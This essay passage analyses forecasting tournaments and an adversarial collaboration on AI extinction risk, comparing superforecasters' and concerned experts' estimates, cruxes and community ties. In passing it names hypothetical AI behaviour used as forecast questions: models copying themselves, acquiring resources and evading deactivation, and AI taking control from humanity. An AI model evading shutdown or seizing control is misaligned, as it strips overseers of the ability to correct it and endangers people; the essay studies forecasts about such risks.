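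Some evidence suggests that the participants started with different general expectations about disasters. FRI found that people with higher estimates of AI risk also tended to have higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Arguments about AI can't easily explain that pattern, but a general tendency to expect disasters or doubt that they happen could. A few months of discussion about particular technologies might do little to change that tendency.

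After the tournament, FRI surveyed participants and asked them to assume that AGI exists by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the economy just as much. The figures below include only people who answered the survey, so the first row differs slightly from the tournament medians.

| AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
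|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

When both groups assume that AGI arrives, the gap between their estimates narrows only slightly, so they disagreed about more than when it will arrive. The gap narrows much more when the deadline is extended by a century. The AI experts' estimate barely rises, which suggests that they expect extinction fairly soon after AGI or not at all. The superforecasters' estimate triples, perhaps because they expect the danger to build up slowly. The samples are small, with 23 AI experts answering the conditional questions, and the survey did not define extinction in detail. But if the groups disagreed about how fast AI would change the world after matching human workers, that would be hard to settle with evidence from 2022, because no such AI existed.

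This explanation fits the results at least as well as biased reasoning does, and both can be true, since a person can start from a reasonable assumption and then defend it too stubbornly.

### Too little time, or too little reason to care?

Participants had their own explanations, many of them practical. One who commented on FRI's announcement spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. That participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another doubted that people could resolve such complicated disagreements in written comments, and had wanted to set up calls. A third thought strong loyalty to teams might have made people stubborn.

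McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But he also said that discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that reading other teams' summaries added almost nothing. The most active participants changed their minds little more than anyone else, so more time in the same format would probably not have helped much. A narrower discussion might have worked better. FRI's 2023 follow-up study tested that more directly because it was only about AI.

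The two sides also had little respect for each other's knowledge. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A skeptical participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said most of the AI-concerned camp understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious criticism of their position. Both met only some of the participants, and FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. But even a good Bayesian who thinks the other side is poorly informed has reason not to treat its estimates as evidence.

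Weak incentives may also have mattered. Participants could score well on the questions about 2100 by describing the other side's opinion accurately while keeping their own. If this were the main problem, they should have converged more on questions that resolve by 2030, where FRI rewarded accuracy directly. Views on the computing-cost question converged more than views on most other AI questions, which fits this explanation. But that is only one example, and participants generally agreed on short-run questions, which left less room for convergence. Weak incentives also don't explain why the superforecasters moved away from the experts, since people with no reason to care would more likely have kept their original views.

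### How far the experts were from MIRI

The superforecasters in the XPT were debating AI experts whose estimates were much closer to their own than to Soares's. The experts' odds of extinction by 2100 were about 8 times the superforecasters', but Soares's 77% implies odds about 108 times the experts'. His estimate was for existential catastrophe by 2070, which includes a permanent loss of control. The experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe, a broader category in one respect because it covers many disasters that would leave most people alive, and his odds are still about 25 times theirs. The AI experts in the survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, while Soares's conditional estimate for existential catastrophe was about 90%.

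FRI has kept participants' employers confidential, so we can't tell whether anyone from MIRI took part. A few people with estimates like Soares's would hardly have changed the median estimate of 29 AI experts. Most of the people the superforecasters argued with thought humanity would very probably survive AI.

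## What did eight weeks of debate between concerned experts and skeptics change?

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration that addressed several complaints about the XPT. FRI limited the discussion to AI, had participants talk on video calls, and asked them to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. After eight weeks, the typical concerned participant still thought an AI catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the typical skeptic did.

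### How the collaboration worked

FRI recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. FRI found the 11 concerned participants largely through effective altruist networks. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%.

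Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the skeptics attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

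The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems have permanently taken control from them.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The subtitle changed from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to exploring its "limits", which fits how little the estimates had moved.

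### How much did the estimates move?

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Nearly all of this narrowing came from the concerned group when measured in percentage points, but the skeptics' small rise accounts for about two-fifths of it when measured in odds. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, which left their median slightly higher and their mean lower.

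Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", so the project may have contributed along with the news. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that falls short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

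So the skeptics' arguments can explain little of the fall in the concerned participants' estimates. FRI also had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part in the debate, so nobody can tell how far those estimates would have fallen that spring without it.

No one in the concerned group was as worried as MIRI's Soares. The group's highest estimate was 65% at the start and 55% at the end. Soares's estimate was 77% by 2070, though for a broader outcome, and his odds are about 13 times those of the group's final median. The skeptics were debating people whose estimates were well below MIRI's, although in odds those estimates were much closer to Soares's than to the skeptics'.

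The severe definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned experts' median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so the concerned group's odds were still about 47 times the skeptics'. As in the XPT, the skeptics thought it would be hard to kill the last survivors, but they also doubted that AI would kill most people.

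Scholars who work with their opponents often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in these collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run joint studies that showed when each side's theory held. FRI's participants could not run an experiment on the year 2100, so they could offer each other little except arguments.

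### Did the two sides fail to understand each other?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that estimates didn't move in the XPT because many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction. He thought a couple of months was too little time for even a smart person to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. If he was right, more time on AI alone should have brought the estimates much closer together.

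At the end, FRI asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side, to check whether they had absorbed them. The two groups' lists matched well. The skeptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants named all three as arguments for skepticism. Both groups listed the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure to be careless among the arguments for concern.

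A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's list included the argument that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, but the skeptics' version of the concerned case had nothing like it. The argument is close to Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's format, and MIRI relies on it when treating doom as the default. The omission may not mean much, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the argument in the survey.

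Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other side. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people said the other group had misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against Alexander's explanation in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument accurately without having thought through why others find it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer. FRI also chose skeptics who had already spent months in the XPT and stayed below 1%, so their resistance is weak evidence of how a newcomer would respond.

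### How to measure a crux

Perhaps the two sides disagreed about the risk only because they expected different things from AI over the next few years. In that case, they should mostly agree once they know what has happened by 2030. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and selected four for about an hour's work each. All but one of the questions had a 2030 deadline.

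Participants gave the probability of a "yes" to each question and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated what they should believe if the answer was no, using a rule that any consistent set of probabilities has to obey. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance that some event occurs. Her estimate would be 6.2% if it occurs and 29.7% if it doesn't:

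0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of her possible future estimates equals her present one. If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now.

Because the expected change is always zero, a measure of how useful a crux is has to count movement in both directions. FRI calls its measure the value of information. Its published values match a standard formula, in which a person's uncertainty at probability p is:

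H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty, H, is zero when someone is certain either way and highest at 50%. The value of information is a person's uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty she expects once she knows the answer. With natural logarithms, the participant at 25% starts with an uncertainty of 0.562. It would be 0.232 if the event occurs and 0.608 if it doesn't, an average of 0.533 when weighted by her probability of each outcome. The crux's value is the difference, 0.029, or about 5% of her starting uncertainty, whereas knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it.

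Half of the concerned participants had at least one question worth 5.3% or more of the oracle's answer, and half of the skeptics had one worth 9.5% or more. These questions differed from person to person. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the best single one for the concerned group was worth 2.4% to its median member, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.2%.

The skeptics could not have expected large changes in their forecasts, and any evidence that they are badly wrong would surprise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%.

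### Why the best crux would settle so little

FRI's other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people's disagreement should shrink on average once they learn the answer to a question. FRI calculated it for all 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a skeptic. The best question asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the pairs, counting both the quick and the hour-long version.

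The pair with the median result on the hour-long version were a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom FRI gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

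To work out the expected gap, FRI needed one probability that METR would find the abilities. It combined the pair's answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of one multiplied by the other), which gives about 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is 1.0 point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a narrowing of 1.2 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and then apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap.

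The expected narrowing is so small because a yes would alarm Yael far more than Blake, widening the gap between them. At Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the widening from a yes and the narrowing from a no cancel out, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which lowers the combined probability to 22.2%.

Resolving a crux can bring two people's estimates together only if they disagree about the answer and their estimates depend heavily on it. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented pair: Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They would agree almost completely in 2030, when they knew whether it had happened.

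Few real pairs were like that. Of the pairs described in detail for the METR question, a skeptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley came closest. Flint gave a 1% chance of a yes and Riley gave 55%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. But the two sides mostly cared about different questions. The table shows each group's median answers, which can come from different people, so they need not average out as one person's estimates would.

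| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
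| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

A solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worry but would not change the median skeptic's estimate. The skeptics wanted to see what AI does in practice. They would multiply their estimates by about ten if METR found the three abilities, or if an AI deliberately swung a democratic election. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release.

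FRI asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how participants would respond to several surprises together. Events before 2030 could still change the disagreement substantially. Adding up the percentages wouldn't show by how much, because the events are related. If METR finds dangerous abilities, for example, AI is also more likely to write improved versions of itself.

### Can people predict what would change their minds?

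Both measures rely on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is reason to doubt that they do. FRI asked twice what participants would believe if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, so the same disaster raised their estimate in the first version and lowered it in the second. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

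The concerned participants also misjudged how much politics would affect their estimates. Many said that particular new AI policies would barely change them, yet three lowered theirs within weeks because of growing political attention.

People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who already fears AI might take "evading deactivation" to mean a system that defeats a government trying to switch it off, while a skeptic might think of a program that restarts itself on another rented server. They would appear to disagree about the event's significance, even if they would react the same way to the same news. Some concerned participants would feel safer if METR found the three abilities, because that would show that testing can catch danger in time.

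As of October 2026, the deadline is more than four years away. The question about METR's findings can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030, and most of the expected narrowing comes from that answer. It could resolve "yes" sooner, but only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading models have all three abilities. A single alarming incident would not be enough. The question about the superforecasters' median can't resolve early because it refers to what they forecast in 2030.

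### Where the two sides agree

Differences about the more distant future explain much more of the gap. Both groups expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, which FRI defined as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so doubts about whether such AI will exist by then can't explain the skeptics' low estimates.

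The two groups differed over what happens afterwards. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people have over other species. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics explained why they expected a delay of centuries. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned expert.

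At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of severe harms that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| At least one severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
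| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole.) The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

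The groups do agree here, but only about a loosely defined danger that includes outcomes much milder than extinction. They stayed far apart on extinction itself. The concerned group's median was 12% for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher estimate than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, for people misusing AI in a way that makes life much worse by 2100. The skeptics may also have given substantial probabilities for later centuries because they had little idea what those centuries would be like.

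The survey shows that "skeptic" is a misleading name for many in that group. One said that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

The groups also disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The skeptics' median was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Across both groups, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Those who would worry less reasoned that people must have kept very capable AI under control for the economy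 to grow that fast. Those who would worry more thought AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, each side found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. Those people were superforecasters for the skeptics and five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and MIRI's Nate Soares, for the concerned group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their own estimates at all if the researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would give some weight to a change among superforecasters, but much less than to one among the researchers.

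Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to follow their own circle because of evidence than out of simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. A skeptic called Gus, whose comments support this reading, was unsure that he should follow the alignment researchers and said it would depend on why they had changed their minds. Deference is still possible, because people who work and socialize with alignment researchers may find it uncomfortable to hold a very different estimate, and superforecasters may find it uncomfortable to differ from other superforecasters.

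FRI's data can't show which of the two readings is right, because both lead to the same forecasts. The skeptics' answers are also harder to interpret because nine of the 11 were superforecasters. When FRI asked what they would believe if the superforecasters' median rose to 5%, it was partly asking about their own future views.

The two questions also differ in a way that may make the skeptics look more closed-minded than they are. The superforecaster question describes an unworried group becoming alarmed, which would be news to everybody, while the alignment researcher question describes a worried group calming down, which would only confirm what a skeptic at 0.1% already believes. It would be fairer to ask skeptics how they would respond if many previously unworried alignment researchers became alarmed.

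### Different ways of reasoning

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagree about how to predict the future in general. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it tend to fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

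A concerned participant called Teshi said, much as Soares does, that skeptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned side multiplies the chances of everything that must go right for humanity to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the pattern might come from the positions themselves, since a skeptic can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history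 needs a theory of why it will happen.

A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it counted against the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He took this one's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against it. He also thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He would have read the result very differently if the superforecasters had moved to 1% or 2%, even though that is far below the concerned group's estimates.

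His point about failed persuasion has some force, but it applies to both sides, since the skeptics also persuaded few of the concerned participants, several of whom had strong public records on short-run questions too. How much more weight the superforecasters deserve depends on whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to a question like this one. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. They would like to test whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust such arguments in other debates, and whether those people forecast better or worse than others.

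## Do the estimates follow community membership?

High estimates of AI risk are common in two overlapping communities, the effective altruism movement and the rationalists. The rationalists are a largely online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well and LessWrong, the forum he founded. Many safety researchers, including people at MIRI, belong to one or both communities. Open Philanthropy, which is close to effective altruism, employed Carlsmith, helped to fund AI Impacts, and paid for FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration. Someone who distrusts these communities could fairly ask whether a high estimate is a judgment about AI or just a sign of membership.

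### Why might members give higher estimates?

Selection could explain a link between community membership and high estimates, since people who already think AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to seek out others who think so. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* raises the same problem for forecasts, since people more interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in them.

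Members may also raise each other's estimates after joining, either with good arguments or by making a low number embarrassing to admit. Survey results would look the same either way, but only good arguments give an outsider a reason to change their mind.

A shared trait could also produce both the membership and the estimate. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments might enjoy rationalist essays and also accept the case for AI doom. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a different trait, openness to unorthodox ideas. He argued that debating the end of the world with strangers for months, in work that felt unpaid, was a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange choice for an academic, so the experts who signed up were probably unusually open. He also guessed that the worried participants would score higher on neuroticism, which he thought might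 reflect a general sense that the world is dangerous.

Following people over time would help distinguish these explanations. If selection explains the high estimates, newcomers' estimates should already be high before their first meetup and change little afterwards. If influence explains them, estimates should rise after people join, even among those who came because they cared about global poverty. A rise caused by pressure should shrink when members answer anonymously or leave. If a shared trait is the explanation, outsiders with the trait should be as worried as members who have it. The reader suggested giving all the forecasters personality tests and recruiting a third group, such as university staff and doctoral students who don't study existential risk.

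There appears to be no study of this kind, but some evidence is relevant. Most of the safety and governance researchers surveyed by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had lowered their probability of a takeover by a single AI system since their first year in the field. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community gradually persuades its members of MIRI's scenario. The respondent who felt uneasy about answering 65% was also under pressure to give a lower number. Such pressure pulls people toward their colleagues' estimates, which in most of the safety field are well below MIRI's.

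The XPT's estimates of nuclear risk give some support to a shared trait. According to figures quoted by readers of the announcement, nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The first figure is about 7 times the second, close to the factor of 8 for AI. Effective altruist opinion explains the nuclear gap poorly, because Toby Ord, a philosopher and leading figure in the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at only 0.1%. That is less than a fifth of the specialists' figure for extinction alone.

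Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, suggested in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that a general tendency to expect disasters might come from underlying beliefs about how fragile the world is, or about whether regulators generally respond well. But selection into a profession would produce the same pattern, since someone who worries about nuclear war may become a nuclear specialist without any community being involved.

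A general expectation of disaster can't fully explain high estimates of AI risk either. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* includes one writer's loosely held estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, which are 50% for AI but only 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war.

### What ties does each sample have?

About 42% of the experts in the XPT and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruist meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's full report that a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes. Attendance is a loose measure of community membership, since some people go once out of curiosity and others share the movement's views without ever attending.

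These shares don't show how much of the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians is due to community ties. Suppose 42% of the AI experts had ties, as in the expert group as a whole. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, so at least half of them answered 3% or more. If everyone with ties did, then only about one in seven of the rest needed to, and the rest could have given forecasts much like the superforecasters'. Ties would then account for nearly the whole gap. But the published medians would be the same if the experts with and without ties gave the same spread of answers. Only a breakdown of the AI forecasts by attendance could decide between these possibilities.

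FRI's 2023 collaboration can't show whether estimates follow community membership, because of how it selected participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists referred the concerned participants, and FRI chose both groups for their estimates. The worried group therefore had ties to the effective altruism community and the unworried group was mostly superforecasters, which would have happened whatever the general relationship between ties and worry.

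| Sample | Known ties | Median or combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 9% had attended a meetup | 2.13% catastrophe, 0.38% extinction |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup | 12% catastrophe, 3% extinction |
| FRI's concerned group, 2023 | Referred by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists | 20% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Invited by the Centre for Effective Altruism | 25% |
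| Machine-learning researchers, 2024 | Invited because of their publications | 10% |

The machine-learning researchers' answers are evidence against the idea that membership explains high estimates. Few of these researchers are likely to have strong ties to either community, yet their median of 10% is the same as the median in the 2020 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, whose respondents had made AI risk their career. The dates and the wording differ, but a person clearly doesn't have to belong to either community to answer 10%.

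Müller and Bostrom questioned 550 people between 2012 and 2014 and found a gap between fields, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while people in ordinary technical research gave about 7%. A taste for abstract argument could explain the gap, and so could worried people choosing to philosophize about AI. The post also mentions a smaller difference among the 2020 respondents. People who worked on policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, and people with technical jobs were more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. Both groups belonged to the same broad community, so a person's work seems either to affect their concerns or to attract people who already had them.

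Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are another mixed group. In the summer of 2022 they put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, against 9% for the XPT's superforecasters. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that the gap might exist because the site is popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. If their views on AI were responsible, the gap should be wider for AI than for disasters in general, but it was narrower. Metaculus users gave about 6% for an AI catastrophe. Their odds were roughly 3 times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and more than 4 times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe of any kind. Alexander may still be right about who uses the site, but if so, those users were more pessimistic about the world in general, including AI.

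### Good forecasters with community ties

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group. Its founders first competed as a team on a public forecasting platform, then invited people with strong records elsewhere, a few of whom are also superforecasters. Some joined through social connections, which made the group more effective altruist than it would otherwise have been. A reader of *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts* noted that one member's record on Metaculus was about as good as the combined forecast of the site's users, even though the member had been aiming for quantity.

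Samotsvety (2022) published its members' estimates of AI risk that September, while the XPT was still running, so later news can't explain any difference between the two sets of estimates. The member who compiled Samotsvety's estimates dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also calculated separate figures for the five of the 11 forecasters who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined Samotsvety.

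| Question | All 11 | The five not highly engaged before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI exists by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

Samotsvety's odds of an AI takeover are about 15 times the XPT superforecasters' odds of an AI catastrophe. This comparison is rough, because an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, or kill a tenth of humanity without taking over. Good Judgment's superforecasters answered a more comparable question in 2023, giving a 6% chance that AGI built by 2070 would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety's 38% implies odds nearly 10 times as high. Its question had no deadline and also covered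 catastrophes in which nobody loses control of the AI. These differences must explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Inside the group, prior engagement with effective altruism went with higher estimates of AI takeover. The figure for the five members without it was 14%, so the other six must have been well above 25% to produce the combined figure. They were perhaps near 40%, if the dropped answers didn't matter much, which would make their odds about four times those of the five. The six were more pessimistic about what happens after AGI arrives, but the two sets hardly differed on whether it will arrive this century, and the five were slightly more confident that it will.

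The five were still much more worried than the superforecasters. Their 14% estimate implies odds more than 7 times those implied by the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. That gap is bigger than the one between the five and their more engaged colleagues. If community membership before joining were the main cause of high estimates, the five should have been close to other good forecasters.

Community membership could still have affected the estimates. The founders chose whom to invite, and may have got on best with people who thought as they did. Several of the five became more involved in effective altruism after joining. Most of the group had read at least part of Carlsmith's report and discussed it over several weekly meetings, so there was plenty of time for the report and the discussions to influence their views. The 14% also combines the views of only three people, because the highest and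 lowest answers were removed.

However, Samotsvety's forecasters still disagreed after discussing Carlsmith's report together. Their estimates of the probability of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a factor of nearly 350 in odds. Good Judgment's superforecasters worked from the same report and ended up far below Samotsvety, at 1%.

The test case therefore shows that forecasters with a good record can give high estimates, but it can't separate the effect of the record from that of community ties. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that three of the forecasters Alexander had praised for their results in his own contest (Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford) gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He added that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the pattern.

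### MIRI compared with other members

MIRI's leaders are far from typical of either community. Soares's estimate of 77% implies odds about 10 times those of Samotsvety or the median attendee at the 2026 summit, and about 30 times those implied by Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a century. Astral Codex Ten reports that answers in the 2020 survey of people who work on AI safety and governance ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so people in the same community can hold almost any opinion.

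Soares's odds of an AI catastrophe are about 150 times as high as the XPT superforecasters'. Samotsvety's odds are about 15 times the superforecasters' and about a tenth of Soares's. Even if community ties explained the whole gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, a factor of 10 would remain between Soares and people who share many of those ties.

Ord and Carlsmith are far from the edge of the community, yet neither has published a figure anywhere near Soares's. This weakens the argument that MIRI's estimates are higher because it is closer to the center, where any influence should be strongest. Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before the XPT. After reading its results he lowered this to between 20% and 25%, and complained in Astral Codex Ten that he could not make his intuition go any lower. This brought him closer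 to people outside the community, but his estimate was still much higher than theirs.

The community explanation is more plausible if we treat MIRI as its own small community. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has little reason to work for an institute whose president and chair expect everyone to die, and anyone who joins will hear their case more often than other people's. Selection and influence could both be much stronger at MIRI than in effective altruism as a whole. This would fit Bensinger's 2021 poll, in which the few respondents from MIRI were far more worried than other safety researchers.

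### How many independent opinions is a group worth?

Whatever makes the members of a group agree, their agreement counts for less if they learned from the same sources. If twenty people read the same flawed book, asking all twenty is little better than asking one. Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and their errors all have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two people. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the group's average error is then:

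σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m fully independent people, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging cancels the errors people make independently but not the errors they share. If 20 people's errors correlate at 0.8, their average is therefore only as accurate as the average of 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent estimates. Adding more people with the same correlation hardly helps, because that number can never exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

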